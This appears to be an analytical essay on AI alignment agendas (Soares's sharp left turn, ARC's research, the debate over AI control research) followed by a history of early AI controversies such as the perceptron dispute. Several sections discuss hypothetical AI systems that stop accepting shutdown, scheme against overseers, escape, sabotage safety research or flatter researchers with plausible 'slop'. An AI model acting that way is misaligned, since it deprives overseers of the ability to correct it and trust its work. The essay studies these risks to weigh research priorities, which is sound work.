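Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point extend much further beyond its training than its alignment does. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre of agent foundations research, calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He thinks the good behaviour its developers trained into it will prove shallow and break down at the same moment.

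His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about reproductive success, which those apes could not, yet they did not adopt it as their goal and even invented condoms. Human abilities, by contrast, grew to include landing on the Moon, although none of our ancestors had survived by being good at rocket engineering.

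Soares also explains why he expects the same of AI. Many different tasks reward the same ways of forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards those methods. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the particular goal its developers want, because good planning is useful for any goal. A system that plans well can also work out that it will achieve less if people shut it down. Soares expects a system trained to accept shutdown to stop accepting it once shutdown conflicts with its plans.

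He imagines a company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions as well as it answers any others. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system suddenly becomes much more capable. Its training still keeps its beliefs accurate but no longer makes it accept shutdown. In this story, the reassuring tests were all run before the change and did not predict how the system would behave afterward.

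A view like this is hard to test, as Soares admits. He said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might too. But he did not specify the levels, and only hoped he would recognise them. Models have become far more capable since 2022, and nobody else can say whether they have passed those levels. Lakatos would have wanted a new prediction that people could check before the turn, and Soares offers hardly any. His prediction could still be true, but a funder has to judge it almost entirely by the analogy and the reasoning behind it.

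### Plans that miss the hard bits

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each, if it succeeded, would deal with the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the entries as imagined conversations with the plans' supporters, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system truthful through a sharp left turn. He pointed out that nobody even knows how to build an AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, and "diamond" is a far simpler concept than "truth". Soares had identified a real gap, but one of the people behind the proposal answered that they had never offered it as a way around the central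 problems and had written that they expected to run into the same ones.

Another plan was to divide AI into many narrow services, none of them dangerous alone. Soares thought that either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would be general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He wanted more people to work on interpretability, but he thought it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions, all of which he doubted: the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI happened to have a design that people could aim at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to aim it.

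Soares favoured plans that would solve a big part of the alignment problem if they worked, even over plans he thought more likely to succeed. He praised Wentworth's work on natural abstraction for this reason, although he believed its key hypothesis was wrong. He also thought well of some agent foundations research supported by MIRI, though he guessed that it would take a century at its recent pace. He forecast "death by problem not assailed", describing alignment as a problem of normal scientific difficulty that hardly anyone was working on.

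He added that he would be much more hopeful about a hundred fairly unrelated attempts, even if he doubted every one. If each of a hundred independent attempts has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But attempts that rely on the same mistaken assumption fail together, and it would be difficult to find a hundred alignment agendas with no such assumption in common.

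### How concrete an objection has to be

Soares had also criticised an earlier ARC project called eliciting latent knowledge. Its researchers wanted to train a "reporter" alongside an AI to tell people what the AI knows, including whether it is considering deceiving them. Soares argued that the AI might gain abilities from somewhere other than training, as humans gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes, and that further training might then not correct it quickly enough. The AI's concepts might also suddenly become unreadable to the reporter. He suggested that a scientist who had learned to decode vision in the brains of early mammals would be unable to decode their descendants' thoughts about topology.

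Paul Christiano replied that he had often thought about other sources of ability, such as an AI that searches for better strategies internally or reasons about how to improve its own thinking. He thought some of these were real problems, but similar to ones ARC was already working on. For example, an AI that is aligned when it begins to redesign its own thinking will itself try to make the new version aligned. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation an AI might run, and then explain why the AI's thinking would keep working in new situations while the reporter failed. ARC had tried this exercise many times without finding a fatal case.

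Christiano meant that a concrete objection comes with examples, identifies the step at which a given plan goes wrong, and would change if that step turned out to be sound. It didn't have to be a formal proof. He had no example of a plan that overcame every difficulty people could describe and then failed because of a sharp left turn, and existing plans failed for much more basic reasons. He compared his position to that of a cryptographer who discovers that an attacker can sit between two people and impersonate each to the other. The cryptographer can respond to that problem by improving the way people exchange keys, but can't act on the objection that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

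John Wentworth answered that Christiano was assuming that stating the problem is not the hard part. If stating it is the hard part, people who work only on difficulties they can already describe may never reach the one that matters. Researchers often sense that many plans run into similar obstacles before they can say what the obstacles have in common, and Wentworth thought they should act on that sense. He compared ignoring it to insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large trial has finished. He recommended collecting failures that seem alike, looking for a precise description that covers them all, and mostly ignoring plans that do not address the shared obstacle.

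Another participant worried that people who followed this advice could spend forever trying to formalise a problem that does not exist. Wentworth replied that they would probably find out, either because no pattern appeared or because the pattern disappeared when they tried to make it precise. This is too optimistic, because we would also expect attempts to fail if the problem were real but very difficult, so researchers could not tell from a failure whether the problem exists.

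Christiano and Wentworth disagreed less than they seemed to, since both wanted to learn from how particular plans fail. Christiano conceded that his approach would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no one could use it to describe the failure, though he had not seen such an argument. His standard is more useful for people who already have a plan, because they learn what to fix. Wentworth's point is a good reason to pay some people to make a vague worry precise, but it does not justify dropping every plan the worry might affect.

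Richard Ngo, one of the researchers whose views Soares had sketched, objected to Soares's confidence. Soares had portrayed him as not seeing why Soares was worried, but Ngo wrote that he was worried for the same reasons and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Soares had judged that the clever ideas people were hoping for would fail, and Ngo pointed out that an unexpected idea is one Soares has not yet considered. Ngo accepted that this made his own position frustratingly hard to refute. He did not think anyone should relax, and wanted more people to work on the assumption that the problem is hard.

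Rohin Shah, whom Soares had grouped with Ngo, agreed that his own plans did little about a sharp left turn. He thought one was unlikely, so he worked on the futures he expected. This is a reasonable reply, because Soares's review is mostly about what plans would achieve if the turn happens. Suppose a plan works if and only if there is no sharp left turn. Someone who gives the turn a 20% chance should give the plan an 80% chance of working, while someone who gives the turn a 90% chance should give the plan 10%. These two people can agree with every verdict in Soares's review and still disagree about which plans to fund.

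Later writers have made the dispute over that probability more precise. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, attributes the human leap to three abilities together: generating new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. People used these abilities to invent things like contraception and ice cream, which changed the conditions in which their old drives operated. The review finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training, and also presents the opposite case, that alignment extends further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn by themselves and how closely people will supervise them. Researchers can at least observe how both change from one generation of AI to the next. The review reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion, though for somewhat different reasons from Soares's.

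### Christiano's search for failure stories

Christiano applies his demand for concreteness to his own ideas. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story of how it would fail. This method led him to reject training on human judgements of predicted videos. *My research methodology* describes two more rounds of the search.

He next considered giving the human judges AI assistants that could point out consequences of a plan the judges had missed. In his failure story, the main AI finds a model of the world through a search so large that nobody can break it into pieces that the assistants could do. The model predicts things the cameras never show, such as which code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable, so developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which unseen computers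 take over the cameras, and the assistants have no way to notice.

Christiano then considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand. His first story of how this could fail involved an AI that simulates everything at the level of atoms and reads its predictions off the simulation, without ever connecting the atoms to the things people care about. When he added detail, he found that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. But the same problem arose when he replaced the atoms with a simpler description that would still be alien to people, and he concluded that the most obvious versions of the idea would not work.

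The atom story is a good argument for insisting on detail, since Christiano would not have found the mistake if he had only said that the AI might think in an alien way. It also shows how easily a method can fail his test. When Shah asked how he decides that a story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm, Christiano answered that he treats a story as basically plausible until something shows that it is not. A method that fails the test has therefore failed in one situation that Christiano could not rule out, which does not show that it would fail in practice.

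Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world when every method he can think of fails. The assumption rules out the stories in which those methods fail. This makes the test easier to pass, but it also lets other people see exactly what a proposal depends on, and experimenters may be able to check the assumption.

No method has passed yet. Even if one does, Christiano does not expect a proof of safety, only some convincing arguments and a few years in which people look for a failure story without finding one. This would be good evidence only if the people searching were good at it, as with the search for alternatives to a scientific theory. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of being sound before the search begins. If researchers would find a failure story for half of all unsound methods, an unsuccessful search raises that chance to about 46%. If they would find one for 95% of unsound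 methods, it rises to about 90%. Nobody knows how often researchers would find a failure story for an unsound method of aligning superintelligence.

Christiano's best precedent is cryptography. He writes that early researchers in the field told informal stories about how somebody might learn part of a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions of security. But cryptographers can let people attack real systems, which alignment researchers cannot yet do with a superintelligence. Christiano thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that theory would produce no big insights and only experimental work would matter. He recommended doing theoretical and experimental work at the same time.

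### Where ARC's programme stands

ARC has since moved from judging whole algorithms on paper to problems with clearer answers. *ARC progress update* (2025) describes a new, more concrete goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling allows. Its author reported the fastest conceptual progress he had seen since his first internship at ARC in 2022. The work is based on a belief called the matching sampling principle. It holds that, for any network design and any level of precision, some method of estimating outputs from the network's internal weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

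The main success so far involves multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method that starts with the inputs' cumulants, which are statistical quantities such as the mean and the variance, and calculates how they change layer by layer up to the output. The method doesn't run the network, and for wide networks its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC has also helped launch a public contest to improve these algorithms.

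The networks in that result have random weights, as networks do before training, so they have learned nothing and cannot be deceiving anyone. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training adds structure to the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in 2025, but any practical use requires a method for trained networks in general, which ARC does not have.

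*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an unusually frank account of what else the agenda lacks. ARC needs a way to recognise the structure that training adds and pass it on to the estimator, but its researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example. According to the article, continued failure to find good examples "will be a huge red flag". The researchers have spent very little time on inputs from the real world, though they now see a series of well-defined technical questions to work on there. They also need a mathematical definition of the behaviour they want to reward, which the article calls the most neglected part of the agenda. A final, optional component would detect when a model produces good results for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture, and the article's author cannot say how it would work.

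*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) raises a more specific difficulty. A method of explaining networks can explain only part of what a network does, and it would naturally concentrate on whatever helps the network perform well. Scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals, may not affect performance in training. ARC's method would have to explain scheming anyway, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance, and the article's author could not see how. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer answers to most of the article's questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

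Christiano calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, and his 10% estimate for its most ambitious goals fits the record. ARC's researchers have solved some hard problems they set themselves, but most of the plan is still an argument that certain tools would be enough to align an AI if someone could build them. The important change since 2021 is that ARC has intermediate goals it could visibly fail to meet, and the first serious one involves trained networks.

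### The case against control research

Christiano and Soares were arguing about plans for solving alignment. AI control is instead meant to gain time and useful work before anyone has solved alignment. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues from four premises that this time and work are worth little.

1. Control research deals only with scheming.
2. It deals only with early transformative AI, roughly human-level systems that are the first to be extremely useful, and does not aim to work on anything much stronger.
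3. Most of the risk of catastrophe comes from later and stronger AI, above all superintelligence.
4. The main way in which early AI will contribute to that later risk is by producing bad alignment research, not by scheming.

If all four are true, control research addresses only a small part of the total risk. The argument holds even if early AI poses some risk. Wentworth thinks estimates of a 2–20% chance that early AI schemes successfully are pretty sensible, but he thinks much more of the danger lies elsewhere.

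In the future Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its early AI to work out how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. The company's researchers have experience only with weaker systems and cannot test the work on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. They believe the problem is solved and go ahead. In other versions, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas, or a researcher devises a check that measures the wrong thing. In one version, someone correctly establishes that the AI is not scheming, but the alignment method it proposed still does not work.

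One reader asked whether an AI that was making breakthroughs in physics and biology would still produce slop about alignment. Wentworth thought it would, because training rewards good work when results are easy to check but rewards whatever the evaluators like when results are hard to check. On this view, brilliant results in mathematics or biology would not be evidence that an AI's alignment research was any good.

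Another reader pointed out that several of Wentworth's stories are about reckless or inattentive managers, whom no technical research would help, and that most of the others describe failures that would ruin any safety agenda. Wentworth replied that good technical understanding makes it much easier for managers and regulators to act well, as it does in electrical engineering. He conceded that some other kinds of alignment research have the same problems to some extent, so a funder who accepts his argument should not simply move money from control to another agenda that studies current models.

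Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, called the essay a reasonable account of control's limitations but not a convincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good, and that anyone who wanted to ignore the problem had to show why it would not arise. He also partly disputed the first two premises. He wrote that control's scope includes getting useful research out of a scheming AI, though researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler. He expected control to reduce risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too.

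Shlegeris had not published a detailed estimate of how important control is. He said such an estimate would require forecasting many complicated events, such as whether an escaped AI would push companies into building a superintelligence they could not control. Wentworth did not say what share of effort control should get. Their conclusions are less opposed than they appear, because an agenda can address a minority of the risk and still deserve a fifth of the effort.

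Other defenders of control did not expect early AI to align a superintelligence directly, the task Wentworth had set for it. They hoped it would instead help people build successors at least as trustworthy as humans and capable enough to take over safety research, a task they considered notably easier. This weakens the fourth premise, although somebody would still have to judge whether the successors deserved that trust.

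About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified a point their disagreement depended on but had never debated it. Wentworth expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite. Wentworth had not argued strongly for his side, and he thought Shlegeris had not answered the core of the essay. He did not mind this, since he did not consider every debate worth having.

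Wentworth thought the usual scheming story was far less probable than several other possibilities combined. The critical AI systems might arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the best human scientists. Reading what models write while they reason might still be enough to catch scheming AIs. Scheming might not arise by default, or might fail because the AIs do not cooperate with each other. The future might also be too strange for any of these pictures to apply. Pachocki's report that OpenAI can rely less on its models' written reasoning weakens the case that reading it would be enough, but does not settle how likely scheming is. Shlegeris added that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it are also scheming, in which case the two problems cannot be ranked separately.

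### A model with two stages

A reader of Wentworth's essay assigned probabilities to the two stages humanity has to survive in Wentworth's picture. The reader gave a probability of 0.9 for surviving early AI and then 0.01 for surviving superintelligence, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The reader assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would double the odds of surviving the first stage, and a billion spent on alignment would double the odds of surviving the second.

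If *p* is the probability of surviving a stage, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling them gives 2*p*/(1 − *p*). To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus the odds. The new probability is

[2*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [1 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 2*p*/(1 − *p* + 2*p*) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

Doubling the odds therefore multiplies *p* by 2/(1 + *p*). This factor is close to 2 when survival is very unlikely and close to 1 when survival is almost certain. The overall chance is the product of the chances at the two stages, so improving the chance at one stage multiplies the overall chance by the same factor.

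| Spending | Early AI | Superintelligence | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Double the odds for early AI | 0.947 | 0.01 | about 0.0095 |
| Double the odds for superintelligence | 0.9 | 0.0198 | about 0.018 |

If both stages are equally easy to improve, work on the riskier one always raises the overall chance of survival more, in this example by almost nineteen times as much. The reader took the model as an argument for control because even the smaller gain, about a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving humanity, seemed well worth a billion dollars. It is worth that much to a funder who can pay for everything. But a funder who can afford only one doubling at a time should spend the first ten on superintelligence, because survival in the second stage doesn't rise above 0.9 until then.

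Wentworth can accept the low chance of surviving superintelligence and the separation of the two stages, since he thinks present control research does almost nothing about slop. But he rejects the assumption that the two stages are equally hard to improve. If scheming is unlikely or easy to fix, people will deal with most of it anyway. The chance of surviving the first stage is then closer to 1 than in the model, so control research has even less room to improve it.

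Control's defenders can reject the same assumption for a different reason. They argue that companies can make early AI much safer without a fundamental breakthrough, whereas nobody knows how to double the odds of surviving superintelligence with any amount of money. But the model favors control only if this claim is very strong. Even perfect control would raise the overall odds of survival only from 0.009 to 0.01. A billion dollars does more good spent on control than on alignment only if spending it on alignment would improve the odds of surviving superintelligence by less than about 5%.

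The better reply from defenders of control is that the first stage affects the second. An AI that sabotages safety research in the first stage lowers the chance of surviving the second, while useful work from a controlled AI raises it. If the money spent on control also raised that chance from 1% to about 1.9%, control would do as much good as direct work on superintelligence. Defenders can also reject the 1% estimate, since working on the second stage has no advantage if that stage is no more dangerous than the first.

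Control's effect on the second stage could also be harmful. Critics in the discussion suggested that more useful AI would speed up the development of superintelligence as much as it would speed up alignment research, and that preventing small disasters might remove the warnings that would make people cautious. Shlegeris answered that the first objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options. The model cannot settle these questions, but it shows that how much control helps or harms the second stage matters more than its direct effect on the first.

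### Missing steps and impossible ones

Wentworth's essay points out that control leaves others to work out how to get from a safely used AI to a sound method for aligning its successors. Soares also identified a missing step when he asked how a truthful AI would stay truthful. Supporters of a plan have to supply the missing step, show that they do not need it, or explain who else will provide it. A critic can show that a step is missing without running an experiment, and this is useful to a funder even if the critic's forecast is wrong.

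Showing that nobody will ever find the step would require an argument that covers plans nobody has thought of yet. Soares does not claim to have one, and he believes people can solve technical problems of this difficulty when they try. Christiano hopes for an account of why every method fails, which would be such an argument, but he has not found one.

Cryptography provides about as strong an argument against an interpretability method as is possible without an experiment. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from the finished code beyond what the program does. If someone could scramble a neural network this way, in the worst case researchers could not discover its hidden intentions by studying the finished weights. ARC accepts this argument, so it plans to watch the network throughout training and record each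 new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. Its researchers do not yet know how to do this, but the argument about scrambled programs does not rule it out.

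## What the rival programmes of early AI show

The cryptographers' argument about scrambled programs rules out one way of reading a neural network and leaves others open. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of a similar kind about the neural networks of their day. Many people concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

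AI researchers had several disputes like this between the 1950s and the 1970s. These disputes are useful cases because we know how they turned out, which we don't yet know for the alignment agendas. But knowing the outcomes also makes the disputes hard to judge fairly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) warns that people come to see past events as inevitable and even misremember their own failed forecasts as correct. It recommends assessing a prediction only by what people knew when it was made.

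### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The first machine had a "retina" of 400 sensors and 512 association units, each connected to at most 40 of the sensors. The association units sent signals to eight output units, each of which multiplied the signals it received by adjustable weights, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. When the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule changed the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, this rule would find one after a finite number of corrections.

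Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron to the press in July 1958. It classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and was correct 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

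According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the machine had learned much less. It treated two pictures as similar if they covered much the same part of the retina. It could not have told triangles from squares of similar size if they had been placed on either side at random.

Rosenblatt was more careful when he wrote for other researchers. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. He called the problem of telling a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. Readers of the book would have had a much fairer idea of the perceptron than newspaper readers.

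### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest task that a single layer of weights cannot perform is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the output unit switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. The weights and threshold must then meet four conditions, one for each pair of input values.

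1. With both inputs off, the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
2. With only the first input on, it must switch on, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
3. With only the second input on, it must switch on, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
4. With both inputs on, it must stay off, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights will work, so no training rule can find one.

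Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output unit. Each input also sends 1 directly to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
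| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to show the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins also wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but at the time nobody had a reliable way to train them.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about large perceptrons whose association units each see only a small part of the retina. One concerned connectedness, which is whether a drawing is all in one piece. They considered four long figures that differ only at two places far apart. The first is in two pieces. Changing it at either place alone joins the pieces, but changing it at both leaves it in two pieces.

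Let *s* be the perceptron's total for the first figure, minus the threshold. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that the two changes add to it. The perceptron must reject the first figure and accept the second and third, so *s* ≤ 0, *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0, which means *a* and *b* must both be positive. If no association unit receives input from both places, the total for the fourth figure is *s* + *a* + *b*. This is also positive, so the perceptron wrongly accepts the fourth figure, which is the same contradiction as in XOR.

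They also proved that computing parity, or whether the number of active points is odd or even, requires at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. An ordinary computer program could solve both problems easily.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but of little use to anyone who wanted a machine that could tell odd from even. His better reply was that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as a temporary step, while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design.

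Minsky and Papert's view of networks with more layers was only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Their proofs are still correct, but the conjecture was wrong. Anyone who later cited the book as proof against all neural networks had confused the conjecture with the proofs. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake with Soares's review of alignment plans, in which he points out real gaps in some of them and also predicts that ideas nobody has had yet will fail.

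### How the controversy closed

Olazaran interviewed the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had stopped neural network research before the publication of the 1969 book that is often blamed for ending it. One was Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University, which had worked hard on training multilayer networks. Widrow recalled, roughly, that "we tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." In the mid-1960s he moved to adaptive filters, and engineers later used his single-layer learning rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

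The group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to train more than one layer. When its funding ran out in about 1966, it hired one of Minsky's students and began building a mobile robot called Shakey. Shakey belonged to the rival programme, symbolic AI, whose researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The group needed well over a year to persuade the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a US defence agency, to pay for the robot, partly because some people at ARPA disliked the group's past work on perceptrons.

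Money was also a motive for Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Minsky recalled that perceptron researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" without seeming to get anywhere, and Papert later admitted to some hostility. ARPA provided about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI, which also had the best computers. A leading 1963 collection of AI papers had already left out neural networks because its editors found the field's progress "barely discernible". Rosenblatt kept working in growing isolation until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

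The sociologist Olazaran argues that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific controversy, because the two sides disagree about which is superior. In his view, people came to read *Perceptrons* as a proof against neural networks because symbolic AI researchers had already won the funding and institutional support. In a later article, he traces the official history of the debate to symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their position.

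He is right that the book did not prove what people said it proved. But his own interviews also give a good technical reason for the decline. Three groups that believed in multilayer networks had tried and failed to find a satisfactory way to train them. Funding better explains why so few people were left to keep trying.

A fair judge in 1969 would have refused to fund bigger single-layer perceptrons. She would also have known that multilayer networks could compute far more and that the main obstacle was the lack of a rule for training them. Funding a few mathematicians to look for one would have cost very little.

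### Backpropagation and ImageNet

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised such a rule, called backpropagation, in 1986. They replaced threshold units, which are either on or off, with units whose output rises smoothly. A tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on a threshold unit's output, so it doesn't show which weight caused an error. With smooth units, calculus gives ∂*E*/∂*w*, the rate at which the network's error *E* changes with each weight *w*. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each weight then changes by −*η* ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size, and the process repeats.

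Paul Werbos had described a version of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and control engineers had used similar calculations since the early 1960s. A small theoretical effort might therefore have produced the method many years earlier. Backpropagation is not generally guaranteed to find the best weights, so it is not the powerful theorem Minsky and Papert had in mind, but it became useful because it worked well enough in practice.

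Researchers in the rest of AI took longer to accept neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet competition, which tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using graphics processors designed for video games. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry.

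No amount of funding could have produced that result in 1969. A reader commenting on the online essay *the perceptron controversy* argues that the silicon needed for large networks would have been unaffordable at the time. So a funder who kept supporting neural networks might have had backpropagation much sooner, but would still have waited decades for the data and the computers.

### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

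Symbolic AI had critics even while it was the leading approach. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and AI* for the RAND Corporation. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language, and that people rely on context and unconscious processes that the programs of the time lacked. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade.

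Dreyfus was wrong to generalise from existing programs to computers as a whole. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that the long-term hope lay in "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues point out that digital computers went on to beat the best human chess players and to win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz full of wordplay. Researchers eventually found ways around the difficulties he identified.

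Armstrong and colleagues regard Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider and think that people in 1965 had good grounds to find him implausible. That description undersells him a little, since he studied philosophers who had written at length about perception and skill. They do mention two signs of quality that a reader could have noticed then: Dreyfus knew the state of AI research well, and much of what he wrote about human thinking could be tested. But he was so combative that the people best placed to use his criticisms had little wish to listen. A fair judge could have accepted his list of difficulties as research problems without accepting his conclusion that nobody would solve them.

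### Lighthill on general-purpose AI

When Britain's Science Research Council began to receive more funding applications, it asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

Lighthill approved of research on practical automation and of computer models of the brain and mind. He saw little value in the category between them, "building robots", which included general problem-solving programs. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If every position in a game allows 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further ahead. Lighthill found that programs did well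 only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

This was a good description of AI in 1972. He was also right to reject predictions that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2000, and to expect no general-purpose system before the end of the century. But he thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and neural networks were reading handwritten cheques in the 1990s. He was also wrong that learning could help a machine recognise speech from many speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

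His weakest step was to conclude from poor results that basic AI research had no separate purpose. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied in the same volume that such research had a clear aim, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, made the same objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it.

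In his review, McCarthy also misjudged statistical decision theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing well under uncertainty. He wrote that it had turned out to have little relevance to AI, but methods based on statistics and learning later took over the field. Neither the critic nor the defender foresaw this, though both knew the evidence well. McCarthy had also bet £250 that a program would beat a particular chess master by 1978, and he lost.

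### Pierce on speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui's Japanese review *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015) takes its title from the letter and summarises its argument. Pierce pointed out that people hear much less of a conversation than they think. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow talk that fluent foreigners cannot, because they constantly guess what comes next. He concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He called the research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no firm knowledge.

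Bell Laboratories stopped its work on speech recognition. Furui reports that Itakura, a researcher on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later.

Pierce was right that sound alone is not enough, but wrong about what else a machine would need. From the 1970s, researchers such as Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated speech recognition as a probability problem. Given a sound *A*, their systems looked for the words *W* that maximised P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*). The first term measures how well the words fit the sound. The second measures how likely people are to use those words, which researchers could estimate by counting words in a large body of text.

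Suppose a speaker says "the ship sailed into" and the sound of the next word matches "pork" twice as well as "port". If "port" follows those words one time in 20 and "pork" one time in a million, the system will calculate odds of 25,000 to 1 in favour of "port". It guesses from context, as Pierce said it must, but it does so using a table of word frequencies, without understanding ships.

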